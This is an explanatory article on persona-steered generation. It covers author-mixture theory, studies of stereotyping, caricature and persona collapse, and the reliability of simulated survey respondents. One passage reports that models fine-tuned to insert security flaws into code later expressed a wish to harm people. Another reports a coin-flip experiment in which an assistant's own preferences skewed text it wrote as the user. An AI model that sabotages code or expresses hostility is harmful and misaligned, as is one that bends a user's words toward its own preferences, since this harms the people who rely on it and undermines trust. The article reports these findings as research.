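# Persona-steered language generation: how reliably models take on opinions and styles, and how this is used to influence readers

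## What it means to steer a language model with a persona

A language model is a computer program that continues text. A persona is a description of who the program should write as, such as a member of a demographic group, someone in a particular profession, a fictional character or a named author. When a request comes after such a description, the answer tends to shift towards the views and style of someone who fits it. Researchers call this persona-steered generation, and the text containing the description a persona prompt. Users write some persona prompts, and operators put others in the system prompt, the standing instructions they give a model before the user types anything.

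Pollsters and social scientists use personas to simulate survey respondents. Game and companion services use them to run characters. Many people open a question with "you are an experienced tax lawyer", hoping for a better answer, and others ask for a speech or an email in their own voice. The idea is older than today's chatbots. *PILOT* (Cisar, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) traces it to datasets such as Persona-Chat (2018), which showed that a few fixed lines about a speaker made a dialogue system's replies more relevant and consistent.

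The survey use became popular after Argyle, Busby and colleagues published *Out of One, Many* (2022; journal version 2023). They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) thousands of short first-person backstories built from the records of real participants in US surveys, and called the simulated respondents "silicon samples". In one test, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, as human respondents had done. Human raters guessed that a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. The paper had more than 1,300 citations by 2025. That year, *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* reported that the silicon samples that best matched human data largely came from set-ups with little or no demographic information, even though the method is based on demographic backstories.

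### From the prompt to the next word

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary given all the text so far, p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). It then draws one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but "bananas" is more likely after "Can you eat".

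A persona line such as "You are a retired farmer" stays in the context for every later token, so it changes the probability of wording such as "diesel" and "my knees" as well as the probability of a "yes" or "no" to a question about fuel tax. A prompt has no separate controls for opinion and wording, because both come from the same sequence of sampled tokens. Early tokens also influence later ones, so once an answer opens with "No", the most probable continuation is a defence of that answer.

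### The model as a mixture of authors

A common explanation of why these shifts add up to something like a person starts from the training data. Very many people wrote that text, and what one person writes mostly hangs together. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona in just these terms, as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict. A program that learns to predict text should therefore gain from working out what kind of author it is continuing. The idealised version is a weighted sum:

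p(text | prompt) = Σₐ p(a | prompt) × p(text | a, prompt)

Here *a* ranges over possible types of author. The factor p(a | prompt) is the probability that an author of type *a* wrote the prompt or fits the description in it. The factor p(text | a, prompt) is the probability that such an author would continue the prompt with this text.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a toy encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. A-types believe the statements on list A, B-types believe those on list B, and O-types believe everything on both, contradictions included. Suppose the lists are equally long and do not overlap, and an article opens with a statement from list A. A B-type could not have written it. An A-type was twice as likely to write it as an O-type, who draws from twice as many statements, so the author is an A-type with probability 2/3 and an O-type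 with probability 1/3. The next statement then comes from list A with probability 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. After five A statements in a row, the probability that the author is an A-type is 32/33.

Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles without labelling their authors. A simple classifier identified the author type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type text 89% of the time.

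The formula is still a theory of what happens in commercial chatbots. Nobody has extracted a list of authors and their weights from one, and Andreas warns that real models infer their authors much less cleanly than the toy model does. *R²A* (2026) splits the same formula into "persona selection" and "persona realization", and presents this as a description of behaviour that does not require two separate modules inside the model.

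The theory predicts stereotypes when the prompt gives little detail. If the prompt says only "retired farmer", the sum runs over every sort of author who fits, and the model fills in the rest with what is common among them. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the weight lies on farmers who oppose a fuel tax. Then 70% of the answers should oppose it, unless the prompt asks for a farmer who supports it. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, add that a few traits massively underspecify an individual. Two runs from the same short description may therefore contradict each other on everything it left out. They do not count this as a model error, because the experimenter has in effect drawn two different people.

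The formula preserves the 30% who disagree, but chat models do not reliably do so. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a model that correctly described a 70 to 30 split when asked for the whole distribution, but did not reproduce it when answering as one respondent at a time. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured how much more strongly a profile predicts a model's answers than real people's answers. They built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one real participant in the European Social Survey, and compared answers to 15 attitude questions. Those attributes explained 0.192 of the variance in the real people's answers, compared with 0.617 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.468 for GPT-5-mini. The synthetic answers followed the typical answer for a profile more closely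 than the real people's answers did, but their correlation with the answers of the person behind the profile was only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

Stereotyping therefore has at least two sources. A short description leaves most of a person unspecified, and the model exaggerates what the description does specify. Suchecki and Florès do not settle what causes the exaggeration. One possible cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

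### Base models and the default assistant

Developers first train a model to predict a very large collection of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, whether a recipe, a forum argument or a court judgment. Developers then fine-tune this model, which means training it further on selected examples or feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and the training rewards the kind they prefer. Fine-tuning produces the default assistant persona, the helpful character that answers unless someone asks for another. Developers keep adjusting that character, and the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the methods as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026.

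*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the author-mixture account its current form. It proposes that pretraining teaches a language model a distribution over personas, and that fine-tuning updates this distribution, with each training example serving as evidence. An example raises the weight of personas that would have answered that way and lowers the weight of the rest. The model still has a distribution over personas after fine-tuning, so the prompt and the conversation can shift it further.

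The best behavioural evidence for this comes from models fine-tuned to slip security flaws into code, which have gone on to express a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. The same code no longer has this effect if the user's request in the training examples openly asks for insecure code. A change in how likely the model is to play each character explains this difference more easily than a learned habit does, since sabotage suggests malice and complying with a request does not. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports the same explanation with evidence from inside the models. It extracted internal directions for character traits from early stages of a base model's training and found that they could still steer the finished chat model.

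Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the account is, and one of their own experiments fits poorly with its strictest reading, in which a fine-tuned model still only predicts text. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. It wrote the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The base model wrote the two outcomes about equally often, so the assistant's preferences had affected text it was writing as the user.

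A language model's default assistant persona interferes with attempts to give it a different one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles and found that the main difference in the models' internal activity between roles was how close it was to that of the default assistant. A model told to be a lawyer would typically offer legal advice but still call itself a language model. They conclude, however, that fine-tuning ties a model only loosely to its default.

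Fine-tuning also narrows the range of language a model produces. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their fine-tuned versions on human conversations. The fine-tuned versions assigned high probability to their own sentences and much lower probability to human ones, whereas the base models assigned nearly equal probability to both. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend base models for simulating people, though these models sometimes drift off topic and stop reflecting a speaker's aims over a long exchange.

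### Four ways to supply a persona

| Method | What it needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | A sentence or a page of text | The model fills in whatever the text omits |
| Sample texts in the prompt | Genuine writing or dialogue from the person or group | Suitable samples may not exist, and they take up room |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples, computing time and permission to change the model | Each new persona needs its own training |
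| Activation steering | Access to the model's internal activity and pairs of contrasting examples | A strong push damages the answer |

Description is by far the most common method because it takes no extra work. Its weakness, according to Cisar and colleagues, is that it doesn't specify which attributes the model should stress. They tried replacing or supplementing the description with a profile of numerical scores for features such as analytical thinking and pronoun use. The answers became more orderly by topic, but when they grouped 47,250 outputs by similarity, the groups hardly matched the personas under any method.

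Sample texts narrow the range of possible authors far more than a label does. Kang and colleagues found that short samples of a specific person's dialogue were enough to bind a base model to a persona without any demographic description. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it does not depend on a prompt, but *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) calls it impractical for services that must switch personas during use.

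Activation steering adds to the numbers a model computes internally as it writes, much as Andreas set the toy network's starting state. It works better for personality traits than for specific people. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared it with plain prompting on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Steering scored slightly higher for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100) but much lower for public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1), whose portrayal requires knowledge as well as temperament.

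### One request, two personas

The following texts are constructed for illustration. The request is: "In two sentences, should the town close the high street to cars on Saturdays?"

A model told to answer as a retired farmer who lives outside the town might write, "I'd leave it be. Some of us come in twelve miles with feed to fetch, and there's no bus worth the name."

Asked to answer as a young bicycle courier, a model might write, "Close it, and honestly do Sundays as well. I'm down that street forty times a day and the parked vans are the whole problem."

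The stance, or position on the issue, has changed from against to for, and the reasons have changed with it. The style has also changed, from the farmer's dry, clipped phrasing ("leave it be", "worth the name") to the courier's quick, emphatic phrasing ("honestly", "the whole problem").

A model can match a persona's stance without matching its voice, or the reverse. "The street should remain open, since rural residents rely on cars for bulky purchases" expresses the farmer's stance but doesn't sound like the farmer. "I'd shut it, and twelve miles is no distance if you park at the edge and walk the last bit" sounds like the farmer but takes the opposite stance. A reader who judges by voice alone would accept the second answer as the farmer's, regardless of what farmers in the district think about cars.

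The distinction also matters outside games. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a persona as a pattern that can alter a model's judgement, confidence and recommendations, so a user who asks for a different character for its tone may also get different advice.

### What counts as reliable

A model takes on a persona reliably when its output passes four checks:

1. The stance is right. The text takes the position that a person who fits the persona would take, or, over many texts, the spread of positions found among such people. People whose traits seldom go together in surveys, such as a liberal who wants higher military spending, make this check hard.
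2. The style is right. Vocabulary, rhythm and manner belong to the persona and not to the assistant underneath.
3. Both hold for new topics and new wordings of the prompt.
4. Both last through a conversation, without persona drift, the gradual loss or change of the assigned character.

Passing one check is weak evidence of passing the others. Style in particular seems to lag behind. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) ran a simulated social network on several different models, then tried to identify the underlying model and the assigned persona from word choice. They identified the model with 92% accuracy and the persona with 33%. The persona accuracy is 14 times chance, so the personas did affect word choice, but the model's own habits affected it much more.

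Steerability is how far a model's output moves when the persona changes, while persona fidelity is how closely the output matches the persona. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* that choosing the more steerable of two versions of a model could worsen its match with human survey answers.

Checking thousands of texts by hand takes a lot of work, so most studies use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. Lu and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-4.1-mini to classify answers as full, partial or absent role-play. The reliability of these scores depends on the task. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) measured agreement between a judge and a human rater using kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Kappa was 0.96 on one task, 0.44 on answers to role-specific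 instructions and 0.12 on another task.

Recognising a character is harder still. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could identify who was speaking in short dialogues from novels, scripts and videos. On cases chosen because a strong model had found them difficult, the best model of mid-2025 was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on responses paired with a fitting or an unfitting persona. It ranked the fitting pair higher about 99% of the time when the alternative was the exact opposite, such as low instead of high agreeableness. The figure fell to 78%, where chance is 50%, when the alternative was a response that suited the situation but expressed some other trait. A judge's score is therefore good evidence that a model has left its default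 character, but much weaker evidence that it has adopted the right one.

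## Opinions that do not fit the stereotype

Many people hold an opinion that is unusual for their group. In polling by the Pew Research Center, 44.5% of Americans who described themselves as liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. A model that can only write as a typical liberal or conservative will misrepresent many of these people, even if the prompt describes them accurately.

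Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) calculated that figure in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, the study that defined the task. They call a persona incongruous if one of its traits makes another less likely in survey data, as with a liberal who wants higher military spending. A persona is congruous if one trait makes the other more likely, as with a conservative who wants that increase. The models they tested date from 2023, so the percentages describe older models.

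### How the 2024 test worked

The stances come from Pew's American Trends Panel, a recurring survey of US adults. For questions with ordered answers, Liu and colleagues turned the two extreme answers into stances, for instance that the US military should be greatly enlarged or greatly reduced. They then looked for the stances that most divided liberals and conservatives, women and men, and Black and white Americans, and chose twenty for each pair, sixty in all.

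The test leaves out stances that more than 75% or fewer than 25% of respondents held. It also leaves out any stance that fewer than 5% of a group held, so every incongruous persona matches a real minority of its group. If a model fails to take on one of these personas, the reason cannot be that no such people exist.

Each prompt described a person by a stance, usually combined with a demographic, and asked for a statement that such a person would agree with and others would not. Every stance had five prompts. One gave the stance alone, and the other four combined it with one of two demographic groups, in either order. Seven models each generated 50 statements per prompt for sixty stances, for a total of 105,000 statements.

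The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and six versions of Meta's Llama 2, in two sizes and with three kinds of fine-tuning: RLHF, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). SFT trains a model on example answers, and DPO uses the same kind of human preferences as RLHF without training a separate reward model.

GPT-4 compared each statement with the requested stance and its opposite, and chose the stance that the statement was more likely to support. The steerability score is the percentage of statements for which GPT-4 chose the requested stance. Since there are only two options, a model that ignored the requested stance would score about 50%.

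People labelled 1,200 of the statements to check GPT-4's labels. The two sets matched with an F1 score of 96.3% (F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of findings that are right) and a kappa of 0.808. The human labellers agreed with one another much less, with an average kappa between 0.175 and 0.429 depending on the model. Nearly all the labels were the same, which lowers kappa and makes the disagreement look worse than it was. Some statements were also ambiguous. One supported citizenship for undocumented immigrants but called for a rigorous background check and a large fine. GPT-4 counted it as support for citizenship, while the human labellers thought an advocate of tougher enforcement was more likely to say it.

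### Where the 9.7 points come from

Averaged over the seven models, the steerability scores were as follows.

| Topic | Stance alone | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 | 16.6 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 | 7.9 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 | 4.7 |

The study's headline result is the mean of the three gaps, 9.7 percentage points, but the gap varied widely by topic. With an incongruous political persona, nearly a quarter of the statements failed to support the stance stated explicitly in the prompt. On gender, the effect was small overall and absent for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

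In the first column, adding a group that fits the stance hardly changed the score, while adding one that doesn't fit lowered it a lot. Liu and colleagues suggest that models overgeneralise from the demographic label. The author-mixture account of prompting predicts this lopsided pattern if the stated stance is strong but not conclusive evidence about the author. Suppose the stance in the prompt multiplies the odds of the model writing it by 19. From even odds, the model then writes it 95% of the time. If four in five members of the named group hold the stance, the odds rise to 76 to 1, or 98.7%, a gain of less than 4 points. If only one in five hold it, the odds fall to 19 to 4, or 82.6%, a drop of more than 12 points.

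The same reasoning predicts a wider gap on issues that divide the groups more sharply. The results matched this prediction, with the size of the human disagreement explaining about a third of the variation in the gap between political stances (R² = 0.325). The gap was statistically significant in 101 of the 140 combinations of model and political stance.

*An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) describes a related failure that occurs when a person's demographic traits suggest conflicting opinions. Models wrote separate claims based on traits such as sex and education. When those claims disagreed, the models did not combine them into the answer the real person had given. On half of the survey questions, they wrote claims that agreed with the question regardless of the demographic profile.

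The fine-tuning method also affected the results. When personas included no demographic, the Llama 2 models averaged 81.1% with SFT, 87.8% with DPO and 90.3% with RLHF. The gains were larger for stances common among liberals and women. For the stance that legal same-sex marriage is very good for society, the score was 71.6% with SFT and 87.0% with RLHF, while for the stance that it is very bad, the score was 76.8% with both. On immigration, the RLHF models scored 10 points higher than the SFT models for a path to citizenship and 4 points lower for stronger enforcement. Scores for approval and disapproval of President Biden, however, rose by similar amounts. The RLHF models were also trained on different data from the SFT and DPO models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training method.

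A model's own survey answers barely predicted which stances it could be steered towards. Liu and colleagues gave each model the original Pew questions as multiple choice, then checked whether it was more steerable towards the stance it had chosen. This was true in 51.5% of cases, close to chance. A multiple-choice test of political bias is therefore a poor way to predict which opinions a model can write convincingly on request.

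### The most steerable model was the least varied

GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest scores in the study, reaching at least 98% on race and gender even with incongruous personas. Its statements were also by far the most similar to one another.

| Model | Politics, congruous | Politics, incongruous | Semantic diversity, all topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100.0 | 83.5 | 0.186 |
| Llama 2 70B, RLHF | 94.1 | 78.5 | 0.415 |
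| Llama 2 7B, RLHF | 93.4 | 78.7 | 0.353 |
| Llama 2 70B, DPO | 90.6 | 81.5 | 0.478 |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 93.5 | 69.5 | 0.431 |
| Llama 2 70B, SFT | 86.3 | 75.6 | 0.535 |
| Llama 2 7B, SFT | 90.0 | 63.8 | 0.522 |

Liu and colleagues measured semantic diversity by converting each statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and averaging the distance between all pairs of statements from the same prompt. Fifty copies of one sentence would score 0. They included only statements that supported the requested stance, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's low score isn't simply due to its giving fewer answers that didn't support it.

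A model can therefore get a high steerability score while giving a very narrow picture of the people it imitates. Real liberals who want a bigger military might cite Ukraine, jobs at a local shipyard or a brother in the navy. A model that gives one of these reasons fifty times still gets a perfect score for stance. One reason may be enough for a single speech, but a simulated survey or focus group needs the others as well.

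### Caricature

The 2024 study borrowed two further measures from *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), which proposed a way to detect caricature in simulated people. *CoMPosT* defines a text as a caricature if it is both recognisably the persona's (individuation) and focused on the persona's defining features at the expense of the topic (exaggeration).

Individuation is the easier of the two to measure. The researchers generate 100 texts for a persona on a topic and 100 for an unspecified "person" on the same topic, then train a classifier to tell them apart. The score is the classifier's accuracy on unseen texts, where 0.5 is chance. A high score alone is harmless, because people in different groups differ on some questions.

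For exaggeration, they also generate texts by the persona with no topic. They find the words that distinguish these from texts on the topic by an unspecified person, and use the embeddings of both sets of words to build an axis running from "all topic" to "all persona". If c is a set of texts' average similarity to the persona end of this axis, then:

exaggeration = [c(persona on topic) − c(topic only)] / [c(persona only) − c(topic only)]

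Suppose that posts about computers by an unspecified person have a similarity of 0.1, and posts by a nonbinary person with no topic have 0.5. If posts about computers by a nonbinary person have 0.4, the exaggeration score is 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, because they are three-quarters of the way from the first value to the second. GPT-4 produced posts like this when asked for a nonbinary person's comment on computers and electronics, writing about identity and LGBTQ+ activism.

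In simulated forum posts, Cheng and colleagues found the most exaggeration for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones, presumably because a vague topic leaves the persona as the main thing to write about. Their caricature score measures only how far a text exaggerates the persona in one setting, so it misses some stereotypes. Asked to write a forum post as a woman on no particular topic, GPT-4 praised a new vacuum cleaner, yet simulations of women had low caricature scores.

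In the study by Liu and colleagues, incongruous personas were less exaggerated than congruous ones (0.114 against 0.146). A liberal arguing for a bigger military cannot rely on stock liberal phrases, because most of those phrases support the opposite position. Cheng and colleagues had earlier recommended more many-sided personas to reduce caricature. But the comparison covers only statements that took the requested stance, so it leaves out the worst stereotyping in the data, where the model fell back on the group's usual opinion. The incongruous statements that remained were also slightly less varied than the congruous ones (0.416 against 0.431).

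### From following a stance to predicting one

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the 2024 design on current models. *Shachi* (2025) reran the caricature test, but on GPT-3.5-Turbo. The 9.7-point gap may therefore not apply to today's chatbots. GPT-3.5-Turbo was already close to the ceiling on two of the three topics, so newer models may well pass this simple test. It is harder to guess whether they would do so with more variety.

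The closest successor, *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026), instead describes each person with a first-person backstory and asks the model to predict that person's survey answers. An answer is incongruous if the person really gave it but it is rare among people with such a backstory. The paper's example is a climate activist who worries about the stability of the power grid and therefore opposes phasing out coal.

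In the 2024 test, the prompt stated the unusual opinion and the model only had to express it. Here the model has to infer the opinion from a backstory. Failure is therefore weaker evidence of a flaw in the model, because the common answer is usually the best guess from a backstory alone.

Their method, QuirkyMind, leaves the underlying model unchanged and trains small components around it. It represents the persona in two parallel streams. One contains the words of the backstory and question, and the other compresses them into a single embedding, which a small network converts into "soft tokens", learned numbers that enter the model as if they were words. Training then alternates between two goals over a simulated interview. The first pulls the model's internal state towards the embedding of the person's true answer and away from the other options, by minimising

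loss = −log [ exp(s(true answer)) / Σ exp(s(option)) ]

where s is the similarity between the internal state and an answer, and the sum runs over all the options. The second goal adjusts the soft tokens so that the model writes the true answer in words. A last round of light fine-tuning adapts the result to the task.

Chu and colleagues tested this on three small models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with twelve Pew questions in each of seven subject areas. Average accuracy rose from 27–29% with a plain prompt to 38–41%. The change varied by subject, with Llama 3.1 8B rising from 13.8% to 48.4% on politics but slipping from 19.2% to 18.5% on religion.

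These averages combine typical and atypical respondents, so they do not show that the method recovers unusual opinions. The researchers split the data by person, so the test used new people but the same questions, and a model could gain accuracy by learning which answers are common. All three models scored exactly 13.8% on politics before training, which is hard to explain unless they gave much the same answers whoever they were simulating.

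The free-text results separate the two groups, but they mostly measure the number of distinct words and the overlap with a reference text, and the groups barely differed on these measures even with a plain prompt. In another test, on the Persona-Chat dialogues, QuirkyMind produced more varied text than three other training methods, but its exaggeration score of 0.862 was the second highest of the four. QuirkyMind is a promising way to keep text varied, but the evidence so far that it solves the problem in its title is weak.

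### Persona collapse

A model can also do well on each persona and still represent a population poorly. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, use the term persona collapse for cases where many different descriptions produce only a few kinds of behaviour. They gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, from age and politics to hobbies. They had every persona fill in a standard 44-item personality questionnaire and compared the results with answers from 2,058 Americans.

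Each set of 44 answers is a point in space, and three measures describe how the points are distributed. Coverage is the share of human respondents who have at least one simulated person nearby. Uniformity measures clumping, where 0.5 means a random scatter and values near 1 mean tight clusters. Complexity estimates the number of independent directions in which neighbouring points differ.

Humans scored 0.57 for clumping and 14.4 for complexity. Seven of the eight models clumped more, with complexity between 4.6 and 7.3. The small model Qwen3-4B had the best coverage, 0.80, but only half the human complexity. MiniMax-M2-Her, a commercial role-play model, did very well on clumping and complexity, but its coverage was 0.06, so its varied population hardly resembled the human one. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 did not help, and the models remained far below the human figures.

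The models that followed their personas most closely also exaggerated them most. Xiao and colleagues measured the difference, in standard deviations, between personas assigned a high level of a trait, such as extraversion, and those assigned a low level. Human groups usually differ by 0.1 to 0.5, and psychologists call a difference of 2 huge. Every model that reliably ranked its personas produced a difference above 6, and Qwen3-32B reached 13.7. A model can most easily keep extraverts ahead of introverts by putting them at opposite ends of the scale, which earns it a high score on a fidelity measure based on ranking.

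Further training on role-play made the results worse in both cases the study examined. One role-play model, built from Llama 3.1 8B, gave the neutral middle answer 83.7% of the time, and its coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16. Yet on a set of moral dilemmas, the same model gave the widest range of answers of the eight models tested, so results from a single test can be very misleading. The study did not include any GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

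Adding detail to the descriptions may not fix this. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that each added attribute drew the personas closer together in the models' embeddings, and that simple personas predicted responses to advertisements and emails better than elaborate ones. This may be because models use only part of a long description. In self-introductions written for Xiao and colleagues, models mentioned the persona's gender 89% of the time and country 86%, but age only 30% and social class 23%.

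Asking a model to simulate a whole population at once may work better than asking it to simulate each member separately. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) compared the two approaches and found that separately simulated people collapsed onto one dominant answer in 85% of cases. The collapse was most severe where one answer seemed the sensible one, but it also occurred on matters of taste such as food.

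### Flattened groups and exaggerated differences

Critics of simulated respondents complain that models make members of the same group too alike and that they exaggerate the differences between groups. Both can be true at once. Suppose 60% of real liberals and 40% of real conservatives support a policy, so that political identity explains 4% of the variance in individual answers. If 95% of a model's simulated liberals and 5% of its simulated conservatives support the policy, identity explains 81%. Each simulated group is nearly unanimous, and the gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to 90.

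Survey comparisons show this distortion. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports much less variety among the simulated members of a group than among real ones. The distortion is not universal. On the moral dilemmas used by Xiao and colleagues, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers.

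Newer commercial models still show partisan stereotypes, but not all the same one. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) gave Republican and Democratic personas briefing material and compared their responses with those of real people. On questions about the rival party, GPT-5.1's personas moved in the opposite direction from people, and on questions about their own party they moved in the same direction but too far. Gemini's personas were close to people on the rival party but moved in the opposite direction on their own. GPT-5.1's pattern resembles a stereotype of hostility to opponents, and Gemini's resembles a stereotype of loyalty. A researcher who used only one of these models could easily mistake its error for a finding about voters.

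*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), is the best-known criticism of models for flattening groups. They used open questions to compare four models from 2023 with 3,200 human participants across 16 identities, and argued that these faults result from how models learn.

Wang and colleagues argue that a model told to answer as a member of a group may reproduce what outsiders imagine, because online text seldom states its author's identity and text that names a group may well be written by an outsider. To test this, they collected answers from members of each group and imitations of those answers by non-members. On questions about life as a member of the group, the models' answers for a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to the imitations than to members' own answers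 in 18 of 24 comparisons. When asked for such a person's opinion on immigration, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border. The effect did not appear on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive.

Their theoretical argument for flattening is weaker. They say that the standard training loss rewards the more likely output and so discourages a range of answers. But if 70% of a group would answer yes, and a model gives yes a probability of q, its expected loss is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is smallest when q is exactly 0.7. A model that learned this perfectly would still give no a probability of 30%. The lack of variety is more likely to come from later fine-tuning or from the way a system picks its words. In the 2024 steering study, diversity scores were lower after RLHF than after SFT, which fits this explanation.

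Wang and colleagues found that replacing "Black man" in the prompt with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought answers closer to those of group members, and that sampling less likely words increased variety, but neither change removed the problem. In *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, Li, Peris and colleagues (2024) defined a persona by a shared pattern of answers to earlier questions instead of by demographic group. This puts people with the same unusual mix of opinions together, and it improved steerability by 57% to 77% over their best alternatives. The method requires survey answers from the people concerned, so it does not help researchers who want to avoid a survey.

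### Predicting real reactions

Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* that stereotyped personas can still carry some information about real people. In November 2025, 1,511 people in Serbia reacted to 56 social media posts and answered questions about themselves. The researchers turned the answers into personas and had 27 models predict each person's reactions.

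Raw accuracy is misleading here. In the first study it was 70.7%, but always predicting no reaction of any kind would have scored about 79%. In the second, four of the models predicted only likes and dislikes. GPT-5.2 was right 67.0% of the time, while always guessing "like" would have been right 69.7% of the time.

The evidence that GPT-5.2 is really predicting comes from the dislikes, which the guessing strategy never finds. The model identified 61.5% of them, and 46.7% of its predicted dislikes were correct, compared with a base rate of 30.3%. Its Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.29, where any strategy that ignores the input scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1.

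A simple classifier that counts words in the persona and the post did better, at 0.36. It had the advantage of having trained on other reactions from the same participants, while the language models had seen none. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that the models were simulating individuals in any depth. In the second study, adding attitudes and habits to basic demographics raised average accuracy only from 61.5% to 62.6%.

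This result is compatible with the failures with incongruous personas. Someone who knows only what is typical of young urban graduates will predict their likes better than chance, and will be wrong mainly about those who differ from their peers. Bojić and colleagues did not score atypical participants separately, so the correlation of 0.29 could come almost entirely from participants who are typical of their group.

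## Using the same persona for new questions, wordings and models

A researcher who has checked a persona on one set of questions usually wants to use it on others, often with a reworded prompt or a newer model. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested how much of what the first check found still holds after such changes.

### Persona effects in log odds

Zhou and colleagues asked a model the same question twice, changing one attribute of the persona, and measured how far the answer moved in log odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of answer A's probability to answer B's. If a model picks A 60% of the time for a cautious persona and 80% of the time for a bold one, the log odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the effect of boldness is 0.98. A move from 90% to 96% is an effect of the same size, because the odds also grow by a factor of 2.67.

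The study covered 57 attributes, from age and religion to sleep quality and a liking for pottery. Each prompt contained a one-line persona, a situation and two options, and the model had to choose A or B. Depending on the question, the model had to give an opinion, judge another person's behaviour or make a decision, such as whether to join a neighbourhood clean-up or visit an exhibition. The researchers tested seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair made up of a base model and a fine-tuned version of it.

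The researchers described the difference between two settings with gains, which are multipliers that convert an effect in one setting into the effect in the other. If boldness moves a base model by 0.5 and its fine-tuned version by 1.0, the gain for boldness is 2. They learned gains from 181 questions, tested them on 45 new ones, and compared four methods.

| Method | What it assumes | What it estimates for the new model |
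|---|---|---|
| Shared scaling | Fine-tuning multiplies every persona effect by the same number | One number |
| Reuse | The gains form the same pattern as in another model, only larger or smaller overall | One number |
| Flexible reuse | The pattern is the same, but its average level and its unevenness can each differ | Two numbers |
| Refitting | Each attribute has its own gain for each type of question | 171 numbers |

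All four methods require measuring the effect in the base model for each new question. They then predict how fine-tuning will change that effect, so they can't be used for a question on which the base model hasn't been tested.

### New questions and borrowed gains

Shared scaling accounted for 62% to 79% of the persona effects on the new questions, measured by squared size. Refitting increased this share in six of the seven pairs, by at most 3.1 percentage points. The largest increase was in OLMo-3, where the typical error fell from 1.054 to 1.010 log odds. After correction for multiple tests, the improvement was significant only in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5.

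Fine-tuning changes some effects much more than others. In OLMo-3, the first stage of fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three question types. In the three models with published intermediate versions, supervised fine-tuning changed the effects less uniformly than direct preference optimisation did. For supervised fine-tuning, multiplying every effect by the same number left 63% to 97% of the error that comes from assuming no change, compared with 22% to 31% for direct preference optimisation.

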